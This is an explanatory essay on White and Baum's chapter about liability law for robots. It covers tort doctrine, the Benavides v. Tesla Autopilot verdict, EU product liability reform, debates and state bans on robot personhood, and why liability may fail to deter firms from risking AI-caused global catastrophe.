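# Trevor N. White and Seth Baum on liability for robots and catastrophic AI

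## The chapter and its case that existing law can handle today's robots

White and Baum's *Liability Law for Present and Future Robotics Technology* (2017) is a book chapter about who should be liable when a robot causes harm. Liability is legal responsibility for harm, which usually means paying compensation. A robotic vacuum cleaner or surgical arm can't pay, so the responsibility has to fall on a person or company, such as the robot's maker, seller or user.

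Trevor N. White, the lead author, worked on the chapter as Seth Baum's advisee, assistant or intern, according to Baum's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025). Baum is executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a nonprofit think tank that studies events that could severely harm or even destroy human civilization. He founded it with Tony Barrett in 2011, and its work on AI deals mainly with social and governance questions. The chapter is the fifth in *Robot Ethics 2.0* (pages 66 to 79), a collection edited by Patrick Lin, Keith Abney and Ryan Jenkins and published by Oxford University Press. It follows four chapters on self-driving cars.

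White and Baum argue that current and near-future robots pose no significant challenge because "existing liability law or minor variations thereof can readily handle them". They argue that robots would pose a greater challenge if they merited legal personhood, the status of an entity that can hold legal rights and duties, because they could then be liable themselves. Robots able to cause a global catastrophe, meaning harm that threatens human civilization as a whole, would also pose a greater challenge.

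The chapter classifies cases by the type of robot, which determines whether personhood is at issue, and by the size of the harm, which determines whether the case is a catastrophe. A control system with no claim to personhood might in principle cause an enormous disaster, and a robot with a mind like a human's might only break a window. The claim about present-day robots covers the cases that actually lead to lawsuits, in which the machines are plainly property and the harms are of a size that courts see every week. What White and Baum called the near future in 2017 has now largely arrived, so this is the easiest of their claims to check.

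### How tort law deals with machines

Tort law is the civil law under which injured people sue those who harmed them. Hubbard (2014), in *Sophisticated Robots*, a law review article on much the same question, describes the American version as a system of corrective justice. Someone who wrongly injures another person must restore the victim, usually with money, to the position they would have been in without the injury. The victim has to prove the wrong and its connection to the injury.

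The same payment also deters carelessness, because a company that expects to pay for the injuries it wrongly causes has a reason to prevent them, and it can pick the cheapest way to do so. A regulator, by contrast, can punish dangerous conduct even when it hurts nobody. A driver who speeds and hits no one owes nothing in tort but can still get a ticket.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under Hubbard's cost-benefit version of the test, a person who runs a risk is negligent if the foreseeable accident costs are greater than the cost of preventing the accidents. Suppose a shoulder harness costs $20 and a company sells 100,000 cars, so fitting it to all of them costs $2 million. If leaving it out would probably lead to ten more injuries costing $500,000 each, the expected accident cost is $5 million and the company should have fitted the harness. If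 it would lead to only one such injury, leaving it out is not negligent. The court considers only the dangers the company could reasonably have foreseen at the time and the precautions that were feasible then.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of a lack of care. Product liability, which covers makers and sellers of defective products, combines strict liability with negligence. In most states a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have cost less than the injuries it would have prevented, which is close to the negligence test. Courts judge missing or inadequate warnings in a similar way. Manufacturing defects fall under strict liability. If the blueprint calls for four bolts and one machine leaves the factory with three, the maker is liable for the resulting injury even if it took all reasonable care in quality control.

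Software fits these categories a little awkwardly. A coding error could count as a manufacturing defect, which brings strict liability, or as a design defect, which is judged by the cost-benefit test. Hubbard prefers to call it a design defect, because a programmer's flowchart is much vaguer than a blueprint and the faulty code goes into every unit of the product line. An injured person can point to the patched program as the reasonable alternative design, but a modern car may run on 100 million lines of code, and an error that is easy to fix once found may have been very hard to find before the sale. Hubbard would let the maker's experts testify to that. Hubbard also expects that makers who can easily communicate with their cars will have to warn owners more often after the sale, and may have a duty to offer software updates.

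These are plausible examples of White and Baum's "minor variations". Hubbard's overall conclusion is also close to theirs. The American system has dealt with elevators, industrial robots and surgical robots without abandoning safety or stopping innovation, and Hubbard sees no case for replacing it.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury has since heard a case about a fatal crash in Florida involving a partly automated car. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo. He dropped a phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

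Angulo and Neima Benavides, a representative of the dead woman, sued Tesla, and the case reached the federal court in Miami in 2021. They alleged that Autopilot caused the crash, while Tesla blamed the driver alone. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer told jurors that the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people. The name matters particularly in Florida because the state's supreme court held in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) that juries may judge a design by what an ordinary consumer would expect of it, and a driver may well expect more of a system called Autopilot than of one called cruise control.

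On August 1, 2025, the jury found for the plaintiffs. It assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla owed $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish or deter. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, written from the defense side, calls this the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a wrongful death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

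Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in July 2026, seven years after the crash. The Chamber, a business lobby, told the court that the verdict expands product liability by creating a duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify the $200 million in punitive damages, given that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Florida's attorney general has also filed in the appeal. Electrek notes that the filing's arguments overlap with those for a state bill, which died in committee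 in March, to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems.

The case supports White and Baum's claim fairly well, because the court used categories much older than Autopilot to divide fault between a careless driver and a manufacturer. Hubbard had discussed nearly the same machine in 2014, a car with a human driver, adaptive cruise control and lane centering. Hubbard wrote that such a car might be safer overall than one without the system, but its maker would still be liable if a reasonable alternative design for the system could have prevented the injury.

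Still, the Chamber may persuade the appeals court that the verdict stretched the law. The case was also relatively easy in one important respect, since a human was obviously negligent. A case would be much harder if nobody was steering the robot and it hurt someone through behavior it had learned by itself.

### Robots that learn

Hubbard acknowledges that if cars learn from experience and from one another, it may be hard to find out what went wrong in a collision, or why, and the injured person may face "virtually insurmountable proof problems." Hubbard nonetheless thinks that current doctrine can address such cases. The plaintiff must bring an expert to show that the designers' use of learned behavior failed the cost-benefit test, and that this failure caused the injury. Under long-standing law, a plaintiff who cannot show this loses.

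This is a rather weak sense of "handle". The law provides an answer, but it may be that an innocent victim bears the whole loss from an accident. Tort law also gives a company little incentive to make its robots safer if plaintiffs can never prove that it was at fault. Much of the disagreement about whether existing law suffices is over whether it need only provide a clear rule or must also compensate victims and create good incentives.

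Rachum-Twaig (2020), in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, asks for more than a clear rule and finds all the standard options wanting. Such robots are supposed to act in ways their makers cannot necessarily foresee. Strict liability may therefore burden people who are no better placed than anyone else to assess the risk. Under negligence, courts would struggle to say how much care is enough. Compulsory no-fault insurance, which pays victims without asking who was to blame, runs into the problem of setting premiums for risks that nobody can estimate. (Hubbard concedes something similar about ordinary liability insurance: with no history of claims for a new kind of robot, cover may be expensive or hard to get.)

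Huberman (2020), in *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, sets out a strong form of the worry about unforeseeable harm. On this view, if no one could foresee what the machine would learn to do, the harm does not trace back to any human wrong, and the victim has no remedy in tort. But Huberman, who cites Baum and White's earlier article "When Robots Kill" (*The Guardian*, 2015), also points to two British cases which suggest that how much unforeseeability matters depends a lot on how a court describes the risk.

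In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate*, a worker left a manhole open with warning lamps beside it. Children dropped the lamps into the hole and suffered burns in an explosion. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the court found liability because burns were foreseeable. In *Doughty v. Turner*, a cement cover fell into a cauldron of molten liquid and an employee suffered burns. The court found no liability because the burns came from an unforeseeable explosion, not from the splashing that the employer should have guarded against.

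A court that followed *Hughes* could say that anyone who releases a learning machine among people can foresee that it may injure somebody, whatever it learns. Under *Doughty*, a court would ask whether the designers could have foreseen this particular behavior. Negligence law already allows both approaches, so unpredictability does not by itself rule out a negligence claim, though victims can't be sure which approach a court will take. The *Hughes* approach helps them only if releasing the machine was unreasonable, because otherwise there was no negligence.

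Casey (2020) is less worried. In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey replies to those who want to drop fault for simplicity that conventional analysis already copes with complexity, and that there is "nothing magical about robots". Rachum-Twaig also proposes a milder remedy than the diagnosis suggests. It consists of a few preset duties, such as monitoring the robot, building in an emergency brake, and supporting and patching it after sale. A company would face only the ordinary law unless it failed to meet these duties, in which case it would be liable on the basis of presumed negligence. Lawmakers could add such rules without replacing existing law, and White and Baum could reasonably count them as a minor variation.

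That would be harder to say of the rule in Guerra, Parisi and Pi's *Liability for robots II* (2022). They start from the view that negligence and product liability do not adequately address robots, and they propose "manufacturer residual liability". Operators and victims would bear the cost of accidents caused by their own negligence, and manufacturers would pay for accidents in which nobody was negligent.

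When everyone has been careful and the product has no defect, the victim now generally bears the loss, and making the robot even safer would not reduce the maker's liability. Under the proposed rule, every such accident would cost the maker money, so the maker would benefit from research that prevents accidents as long as it saves more than it costs. Guerra and colleagues expect safer robots to become cheaper and drive unsafe ones out of the market. They also expect the rule to lead operators to use robots only as much as is worthwhile.

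Hubbard had already objected to schemes of this kind. A system that drops fault still has to define which accidents it covers, including whether the maker pays when bad weather caused the crash or when the robot was involved but worked as intended. Hubbard thought that making manufacturers pay for every accident involving a driverless car could severely hinder innovation, especially while most other cars still have human drivers. Guerra and colleagues' rule avoids part of this objection because careless humans are liable for their own carelessness, but the objection still applies to the bad-weather cases. The rule's appeal therefore depends on how many robot accidents turn out to involve nobody's negligence, which is an empirical question.

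Law reformers disagree about whether existing law is adequate. A committee of the British Columbia Law Institute rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new law of torts and recommended adapting the existing one, according to BCLI's *Release of Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2024). This is very close to White and Baum's position. *Embodied AI* (2025), a survey of American, British and EU policy, finds existing rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles insufficient and calls for clearer liability frameworks. But the risks it lists include mass surveillance and economic disruption, and White and Baum could accept that tort law will not deal with those while maintaining that it deals with crashes.

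### Europe's new rules

The European Union has gone further than adapting case law. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and Hamon (2022), working at the European Commission's research center, used hypothetical accidents to examine what a victim would have to prove. They found that an AI system's opacity and continuous learning can make causation very difficult to establish, and concluded that lawmakers needed to lighten the victim's burden of proof.

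In 2024, the EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that already made producers strictly liable for defective products. The new directive expressly covers software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm. The court must then presume that this is so, and the company can try to rebut the presumption.

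For the software in robots, this is probably a minor variation on the old law. Hubbard thought American courts were very unlikely to treat the code inside a car as separate from the car. Software sold on its own is more contentious in the United States. AI developers there argue that state product liability laws do not cover their models, according to *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (Tsalidis, 2026), a paper from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group.

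The presumptions are a bigger change. Liability still requires a defect, an injury and a link between them, so the structure of the old law survives. But Hubbard predicted that American victims would have little success in changing the burden of proof, because such a change "would radically expand the liability of sellers and designers". By that standard, the EU has made a substantial change for the learning, opaque machines on which Hubbard's defense of existing law looked weakest. White and Baum can still say that a liability system is handling robots, but it is harder to say that the law of 2017 needed only small adjustments to do so.

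In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made ordinary fault-based claims over harm from AI easier to prove, including claims against the people and companies that use it. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone who blames a robot's careless operator rather than its manufacturer must therefore still prove negligence under national law.

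## Whether a robot could itself be held liable

The jury in *Benavides* divided responsibility between a driver and a company, and the car could not be a defendant. White and Baum's second claim is about robots that might be defendants because they "merit legal personhood and thus can be held liable".

The "thus" skips some steps. Legislators might refuse to make a robot a legal person even if it deserved to be one. They might also give that status to a machine that doesn't deserve it because doing so is convenient, as they have long done with corporations. And even if a court can order a robot to pay, the robot may have no money, or the order may not change how it behaves.

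### What it would take to merit personhood

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of legal person. The law creates fictional persons, such as corporations, but only recognizes natural persons, meaning humans, who have rights because of facts about their nature. The idea of "meriting" personhood fits natural persons much better.

In *Do Androids Dream?* (2011), Hubbard proposed a test for this second kind. Hubbard imagines a university's computer system announcing that it is a person and refuses to be property. It offers the university 70% of its computing capacity in exchange for power and upkeep. The machine is claiming that its capacities match a human's and that it therefore has the right to own itself.

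Hubbard would grant the second claim if the machine can prove the first, unless there is a very good reason not to. It must have three capacities:

- It can interact with its environment and engage in complex thought and communication.
- It has a sense of being a self, and cares about achieving its plan for its life.
- It can live in a community with other persons, based at least on mutual self-interest.

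This is a test for self-ownership, and Hubbard sets aside both moral personhood and wider civil and political rights. It does bear on liability, though. In John Locke's theory, which Hubbard takes as a starting point, whoever owns themselves also owns the fruits of their labor. The imaginary computer keeps 30% of its capacity and could presumably sell it, so it might have money to pay damages. (Locke's theory also raises the awkward question of whether the computer is itself the fruit of its builders' labor.)

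Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, offer a similar alternative to the usual debate over whether AI systems are sentient. They start from the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a person has the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. Hubbard also takes from Rawls the idea of a life lived according to a plan.

Any such test would be hard to apply. A chatbot can easily produce the university computer's message, so the message alone proves very little. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25% to 30% that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. This suggests that the question is worth asking, although having inner experience isn't the same as passing Hubbard's test.

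### One robot and two lawsuits

Suppose a hospital owns a robot porter that learns its own routes. The robot takes a corner too fast and breaks a visitor's hip, causing the visitor $400,000 in losses.

Under present law, the visitor cannot sue the robot porter. Robots are property, as Michalski (2018) explains in *How to Sue a Robot*, so the visitor has to sue the owner. An American appeals judge wrote in 1984 that "robots cannot be sued", although Casey points out that the judge meant only that nobody can sue them personally. Courts hear some cases nominally against objects, such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828). These cases let a court decide who gets the object when the owner is absent or unknown, and Alexander and colleagues stress that they do not make the wine responsible for anything.

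So the visitor sues the hospital, and perhaps the manufacturer under product liability. The court asks whether the hospital supervised the robot porter with reasonable care and whether its design was defective. If the visitor wins, the hospital, the manufacturer or their insurers pay. The hospital can then take the porter out of service, and the manufacturer can correct the software.

The law already holds owners, rather than the animals themselves, liable for some harm done by animals, even though a dog moves by itself and can surprise its owner. Alexander and colleagues give this strict liability as an example of how the law traces harm done by an object back to a person, although the details vary with the place and the animal. The precedent shows that the law can deal with unpredictable behavior without creating a new legal person. It fits robots imperfectly, because a dog's owner can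 train or leash the dog, while a hospital probably can't inspect or change its robot porter's software. Lawmakers who copied the rule would have to decide whether to treat the owner or the manufacturer as the one in control of the robot.

Michalski considers animals, children, employees and corporate subsidiaries as models, concludes that none of them fits, and would create a new category of defendant that borrows from several of them. There is some precedent for giving an entity legal status piece by piece. In 1809 the US Supreme Court held that a corporation was "certainly not a citizen" for the purpose of deciding which cases federal courts could hear, but by 1844 it was treating a corporation much like a citizen of the state that created it.

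If the law made the porter a person and the visitor sued it, the court would have to decide whether the porter itself was careless. That would require a standard of care for robots, and it isn't obvious whether the porter should match a careful human or a typical machine of its kind. The best argument for making robots liable is probably that the visitor would no longer have to trace a learned habit back to a programmer's bad decision, which Hubbard thought might be nearly impossible.

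The visitor may not be able to collect the full damages, because the porter owns only what somebody has given it. If the manufacturer put $50,000 in the porter's account, the visitor is $350,000 short. The porter is then judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages a court could award, just as a company may be too poor to pay for a vast harm.

How bad this is for the visitor depends on whether the porter replaces the other defendants or joins them. A hospital usually has to pay for the negligence of a nurse it employs, even though the nurse is a person the patient can also sue. If the law treated the porter like the nurse, the visitor could sue the porter as well as the other defendants. If the porter's liability replaced everyone else's, the manufacturer could escape liability at little expense.

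Critics of robot personhood mostly have the second arrangement in mind. Oxford Law Blogs' *Robot Liability* (2018) argues that separate legal status would shield manufacturers and users, whatever one thinks about a robot's intelligence. In *Should AIs be people too?*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) describes how a company might exploit that status by setting up an AI entity, having it make decisions the company considers too risky to make itself, and letting it fail when things go wrong.

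Corporations already shield their investors, who can generally lose only what they put in. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, notes that limited liability is usually justified as encouraging investment, and that courts can sometimes look behind a company to hold the people abusing it liable. Courts could do the same with robots. But Chesterman adds that if a human can manipulate an AI system to escape liability, the system may not deserve separate personhood.

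Lawmakers could close the $350,000 gap by requiring the porter to have, say, $1 million of insurance. Robohub's *Law-abiding robots*, a 2016 comment on a draft of the European proposal discussed below, suggests that insurance may also be better than compensation at encouraging safety work. An insurer that charges less for safer robots gives manufacturers a reason to build them. But the hospital or the manufacturer, rather than the robot, would almost certainly pay the premium. Chesterman observes that if payments came from a central fund, much as under compulsory insurance, the robot's personality "would be a mere formality".

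Lawmakers could also keep the manufacturer liable alongside the porter. The visitor could then collect from a company with money, and that company would have a reason to redesign the porter. Both remedies would work just as well if the porter remained property, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to make ordinary robots persons to compensate victims.

### Whether a penalty would change anything

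Damages are also supposed to encourage care. Chesterman doubts that criminal fines, at least, would have this effect on an AI system. A fine on a corporation works through its human managers, who want to avoid losses. A fine on an AI system would shape its behavior only if it were programmed to maximize economic gain without regard for the underlying criminal law. A robot porter trained to deliver clean sheets quickly, for example, would have no reason to avoid losing money.

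The designers could make the robot porter care about penalties, but then they might as well make it care about not hitting visitors. Chesterman suggests that a more natural response to an AI system's offense is to treat it as an error to debug, and notes that a government can recall a product or revoke a license without making anything a legal person. Brakel adds that a company can copy an AI system thousands of times overnight. Bankrupting one porter would not change a thousand identical ones, but the company could install a corrected program on all of them.

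Unlike the porter, Hubbard's university computer has a plan for its life, so losing money or freedom would set back something it cares about, and a penalty might deter it. It might also have earnings. But the remedies that work for the porter are harder to apply to the computer. Nobody owns it, so there is no owner to sue. Its builders could argue that they are no more responsible for its decisions than parents are for an adult child's, and it would be strange for a court to call the computer both a person and a defective product in the same judgment.

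White and Baum's expectation of "a greater challenge" seems most convincing here. For the porter, personhood is an optional legal device and probably a poor one. For a machine that really passed Hubbard's test, refusing personhood would keep the liability rules simple but treat an equal as property. Alexander and colleagues reach a compatible view out of concern for the law's coherence. They think today's difficult liability cases may be manageable while AI systems remain objects, but expect serious trouble if the law treats all future systems that way.

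### Electronic persons and legal duties

In 2017, the year White and Baum's chapter appeared, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution asking the European Commission to consider a specific legal status for robots in the long run. Under that status, at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Experts opposed the idea in an open letter, and by April 2018 Politico was describing Europe as divided over robot personhood. The Commission did not mention the idea when it announced its AI plans that year.

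Chesterman accepts that governments could make AI systems legal persons, as New Zealand has done for a river and India for temples, but that doesn't mean they should. Chesterman thinks advocates often overstate the gaps in accountability that personhood is supposed to fill, and that filling them this way would shift responsibility away from the humans and companies that now bear it. Chesterman also notices that advocates tend to mix two grounds for personhood. They compare AI systems to corporations, which are legal persons because that is useful, but their examples suggest machines so like humans that they would deserve the status.

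The comparison with corporations still has supporters. Brakel, who opposes AI personhood, reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times* in June 2026. Brakel distinguishes a "thin" personhood, which mainly lets an entity own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued, from a "thick" one that includes political rights. Liability requires only the thin kind, so the warning about liability shields is an objection to it, but warnings about millions of AI voters are not.

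Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI have argued for giving AI agents legal duties, which need not involve full personhood. An agent could have a duty not to commit fraud, for example, without any right to own a house. This avoids much of the dispute about what machines deserve. But Chesterman points out that an agent with only obligations could not pay damages, because it could not own property. Such duties may therefore be more useful as a standard for how developers design and test their agents than as a source of compensation, which a human or company would still have to pay. Salib and Goldstein (2026) start instead from rights, which they defend as a means to human safety rather than AI welfare.

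### American bans on AI personhood

Several American states have decided this question by statute. Idaho passed the first such law in July 2022, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the *California Law Review*. North Dakota followed in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. Tennessee's law clarifies that "person" in the state's code does not include AI, software or any type of machine, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*.

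Other states have considered similar bills. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, wanted to prevent people from using AI to "avoid accountability", according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026). The bill had apparently stalled by June, when Maynard told High Plains Public Radio he would look for ways to revive some of his ideas. Ohio's bill was in committee in the spring. It would also deny AI systems legal rights as property owners, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*.

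These laws stop a company from blaming a robot that cannot pay, but the visitor with the broken hip must still prove that the hospital was negligent or the porter defective. Tsalidis's July 2026 paper for the Future of Life Institute proposes a model bill for the states that goes further. It would deny AI models personhood and classify the most powerful ones as products. The developer would count as the manufacturer unless someone else had substantially and unforeseeably altered the model. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model "acted on its own", and contracts that shift the developer's liability to other businesses would be void.

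The bill would cover only general-purpose models that took 10²⁶ computing operations to train and could cause death, serious injury or disruption to critical infrastructure if left uncontrolled. A robot hospital porter running on a narrow program would remain under ordinary law.

Product status is a sensible answer to the shield problem because it leaves liability with a company that can pay and can change the design. It does not settle how to treat a machine that passes Hubbard's test. In The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost, who runs The Harder Problem, objects that none of the state bans expires, provides for scientific review, or distinguishes present AI systems from later ones. Rost would add a clause requiring legislators to renew a ban after ten years, or to reconsider it if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had materially changed. While a ban lasted, companies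 would still be unable to shift blame onto their software. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's ban in court, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. Rost listed that case as pending in June 2026.

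## The argument that liability law fails in a global catastrophe

Keeping liability with a robot's developer protects victims only if the developer can pay and someone is left to enforce payment. White and Baum's third claim is that liability law would face a greater challenge "if future robots could cause major global catastrophe". This claim applies to any type of robot because it depends only on the size of the harm.

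Saying that a catastrophe poses a greater challenge to liability law is milder than saying that the law fails. Anđelić (2017), reviewing *Robot Ethics 2.0* for the journal *Prolegomena*, describes the chapter as an analysis of "the insufficient existing legal framework", which fits White and Baum's view of future robots but leaves out their confidence about present ones. White and Baum do not explain in their abstract why a catastrophe would strain the law, so any explanation is partly a reconstruction. The most likely explanation is that the threat of paying damages no longer deters companies. The company responsible may be unable to pay the damages even if the courts still function, or the disaster may leave no victims to bring a case, no judges to hear it and no company to defend it.

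Which of these happens depends on how bad the disaster is. Wilson's *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, written at GCRI, cites a rough threshold under which an event that killed 10,000 people would not be a global catastrophe but one that killed 10 million would. The Spanish flu and both world wars meet this threshold, and many countries had working courts throughout all three. The threshold is therefore well below the level of harm that threatens civilization as a whole. Wilson treats extinction, or severe and permanent damage to human life, as a special kind of global catastrophe, and the courts themselves might disappear in a catastrophe of that kind.

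### A company too poor to pay

In the hospital example, the robot porter had $50,000 to cover a $400,000 injury, and one remedy was to keep its manufacturer liable too. In a catastrophe, the manufacturer itself has too little money. Kovac (2021), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards*, argues that if AI develops in ways its designers did not intend, the people and companies behind it may be judgment-proof. Tort law might then neither deter carelessness nor insure victims against losses.

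A hypothetical example shows how large the problem could be. Suppose an AI system has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster that kills ten million people, and the firm that runs it has $1 trillion in assets. If a court valued each death at $1 million, which is well below the figures American regulators use, the harm would come to $10 trillion.

The expected harm, meaning the harm multiplied by its probability, is $10 billion. But the firm can't pay out more than the $1 trillion it has, so its expected liability is at most $1 billion. Suppose a safety measure costing $2 billion would halve the risk. It would save society $5 billion in expected harm, so it is worth buying. But under strict liability it would save the firm at most $0.5 billion in expected payments, so a firm that cared only about money would not buy it.

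Negligence works slightly better here than strict liability. A firm that buys the safety measure has taken reasonable care, so it owes nothing even if the disaster happens. The measure therefore saves it the full $1 billion in expected liability, but that is only half of what the measure costs. The firm would need $2 trillion in assets to have enough reason to buy the measure under negligence, and $4 trillion under strict liability.

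The figure of $1 trillion is probably also too high. A company with that stock market value may have much less for its victims to collect, because the value depends largely on expected future profits, and a company that had just killed ten million people would not make much profit.

Kovac draws on a general model of this problem by the economist Steven Shavell. Let *x* be the amount a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of spending, *h* the harm and *y* the firm's assets. Society does best when *x + p(x)h* is as small as possible. If each extra dollar of care does less good than the one before, this happens where *−p′(x)h = 1*, meaning that the last dollar spent prevents one dollar of expected harm. A strictly liable firm whose assets are smaller than the harm instead minimizes *x + p(x)y*, which happens where *−p′(x)y = 1*. Since *y* is smaller than *h*,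 the firm spends too little on care, and it spends less the fewer assets it has.

Suppose that spending *x* billion dollars on care reduces the probability of disaster to 0.1% divided by (1 + *x*/2), so that spending $2 billion halves the risk, as before. Society would want the firm to spend about $2.5 billion. A firm with $4 trillion in assets would choose to spend about $0.8 billion, and the firm with $1 trillion would spend nothing.

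That last result depends on the formula. If the firm could halve the risk for $100 million, it would have good reason to do so, since it would save up to $500 million in expected payments. Even a judgment-proof firm has an incentive to take cheap precautions, but it neglects expensive ones, including some that would be well worth their cost to everyone else.

Insurance and additional defendants can narrow the gap. If the firm's cloud provider and chip supplier were also liable and had $3 trillion each, the victims could collect $7 trillion of their $10 trillion in losses. But Kovac notes, following Shavell, that insurance can increase carelessness if the insurer cannot monitor the care its customer takes. An insurer would have trouble monitoring an AI system whose designers did not foresee its behavior. The insurer's assets are also limited, so a large enough disaster would make it judgment-proof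 too.

Kovac concludes that the debate comes down to efficient safety regulation before the harm occurs, and would keep AI within existing legal categories instead of creating an electronic person. Kovac also worries that liability might deter data providers, operators and software engineers too much and hamper innovation. Liability can deter too much and too little at the same time, since a company may be overcautious about harms it could pay for and careless about the few that would bankrupt it many times over.

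### When the courts do not survive

If the same disaster destroyed the legal system, the firm's expected liability would be zero. Insurance or extra defendants wouldn't change this, because nobody could make a claim.

The firm would still lose its $1 trillion in a disaster that ends civilization, so a 0.1% chance of one costs it $1 billion in expectation. That is also the most that liability could have cost it in the earlier case. The firm might therefore have about as much incentive to be careful as before, but none of that incentive would come from the law.

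The firm's executives would presumably want to avoid a catastrophe that would kill them too, which is probably the best reason to doubt that the absence of courts matters much. But drivers can also die in the crashes they cause, and tort law still holds them liable, because people who weigh only their own safety do not take enough care of everyone else's. An executive who accepts a 0.1% chance of dying in return for an enormous fortune imposes the same risk on eight billion other people who will not share the fortune. And an executive who thinks that a rival would build the same system anyway may not expect to be much safer by holding back.

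Even if some courts survive a catastrophe, liability could be much less than the firm's assets would allow. A dead person's relatives or estate usually bring the claim for the death, so if whole families died, there might be nobody to claim for part of the harm. The surviving courts might also be in a different country from the firm's remaining assets.

Wilson finds a similar weakness in a real liability scheme. In 2010, countries adopted the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, an agreement on liability for damage that genetically modified organisms cause across borders. It covers accidental releases, such as the escape of an engineered virus from a laboratory. Wilson objects that it mainly provides redress once the organism is out, whereas a global catastrophe must be prevented altogether. The protocol does require operators to respond before any damage occurs if there is a "significant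 likelihood" of it. A 0.1% chance of $10 trillion in harm would probably not meet that test, even though it is as bad in expectation as a certain loss of $10 billion.

### Whether a court could stop the project first

Courts can issue an injunction, an order to stop doing something, before any harm occurs. A defendant who could not pay damages after a disaster can still obey an order before it. If people could obtain injunctions against dangerous AI projects, tort law would address both problems.

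Several people tried this against the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, switched it on in September 2008, after it had taken fourteen years and cost at least $8 billion. They feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet" that would convert the planet into super-dense matter. They asked courts in the United States, Switzerland and Germany, as well as the European Court of Human Rights, to stop the collider, but by Wilson's account every attempt failed.

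The American case was *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy*. Walter Wagner, a nuclear physicist, and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii under a statute that requires environmental review of major federal actions. The district court held that the American government's part in the European project was not a major federal action, and that the political process was the proper place to deal with the collider's risks. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit held that Wagner lacked standing, the right to bring a case, because he had not shown an actual injury or a credible threat of one. It found that he had shown at most "potential adverse consequences" and that the destruction of the Earth was too speculative to qualify as a credible threat.

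Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a claim by Gabriele Schröter because it considered the theories about black holes and strange matter unsubstantiated, though it recommended a conference on the collider's safety. Otto Rössler, a German scientist, asked the European Court of Human Rights for an emergency injunction based on the rights to life and to private and family life. The court refused in a short email without giving reasons.

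Wilson thinks courts are badly equipped for cases like these. The judges had no scientific expertise, and they dismissed the claims before hearing the testimony and cross-examination that might have helped them judge the science. Wilson also argues that the American test for standing makes extreme risks almost impossible to challenge, because such risks are usually improbable and the test takes no account of how bad they would be.

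This contrasts with negligence, where a court multiplies the probability of harm by its size. Wilson cites the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate of one in 50 million for a collider catastrophe. With about 6.7 billion people alive in 2008, that is roughly 130 expected deaths. Wilson also attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord an estimate between one in a million and one in 10,000, or between 6,700 and 670,000 expected deaths. If the operator of a chemical plant imposed a risk of that size on its neighbors, a court would ask whether a cheap precaution could reduce it.

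But there is a good reason for the courts' caution. Anyone can invent a theory on which a new machine destroys the world, and multiplying a made-up probability by several billion lives will always give an alarming number. A court that accepted such numbers would let any determined critic halt any ambitious experiment. The collider has not destroyed the Earth, and an injunction would have sacrificed its discoveries for nothing. (Its safe operation so far says little about who estimated the risk correctly, because even a danger of one in 10,000 would almost always lead to a safe outcome.)

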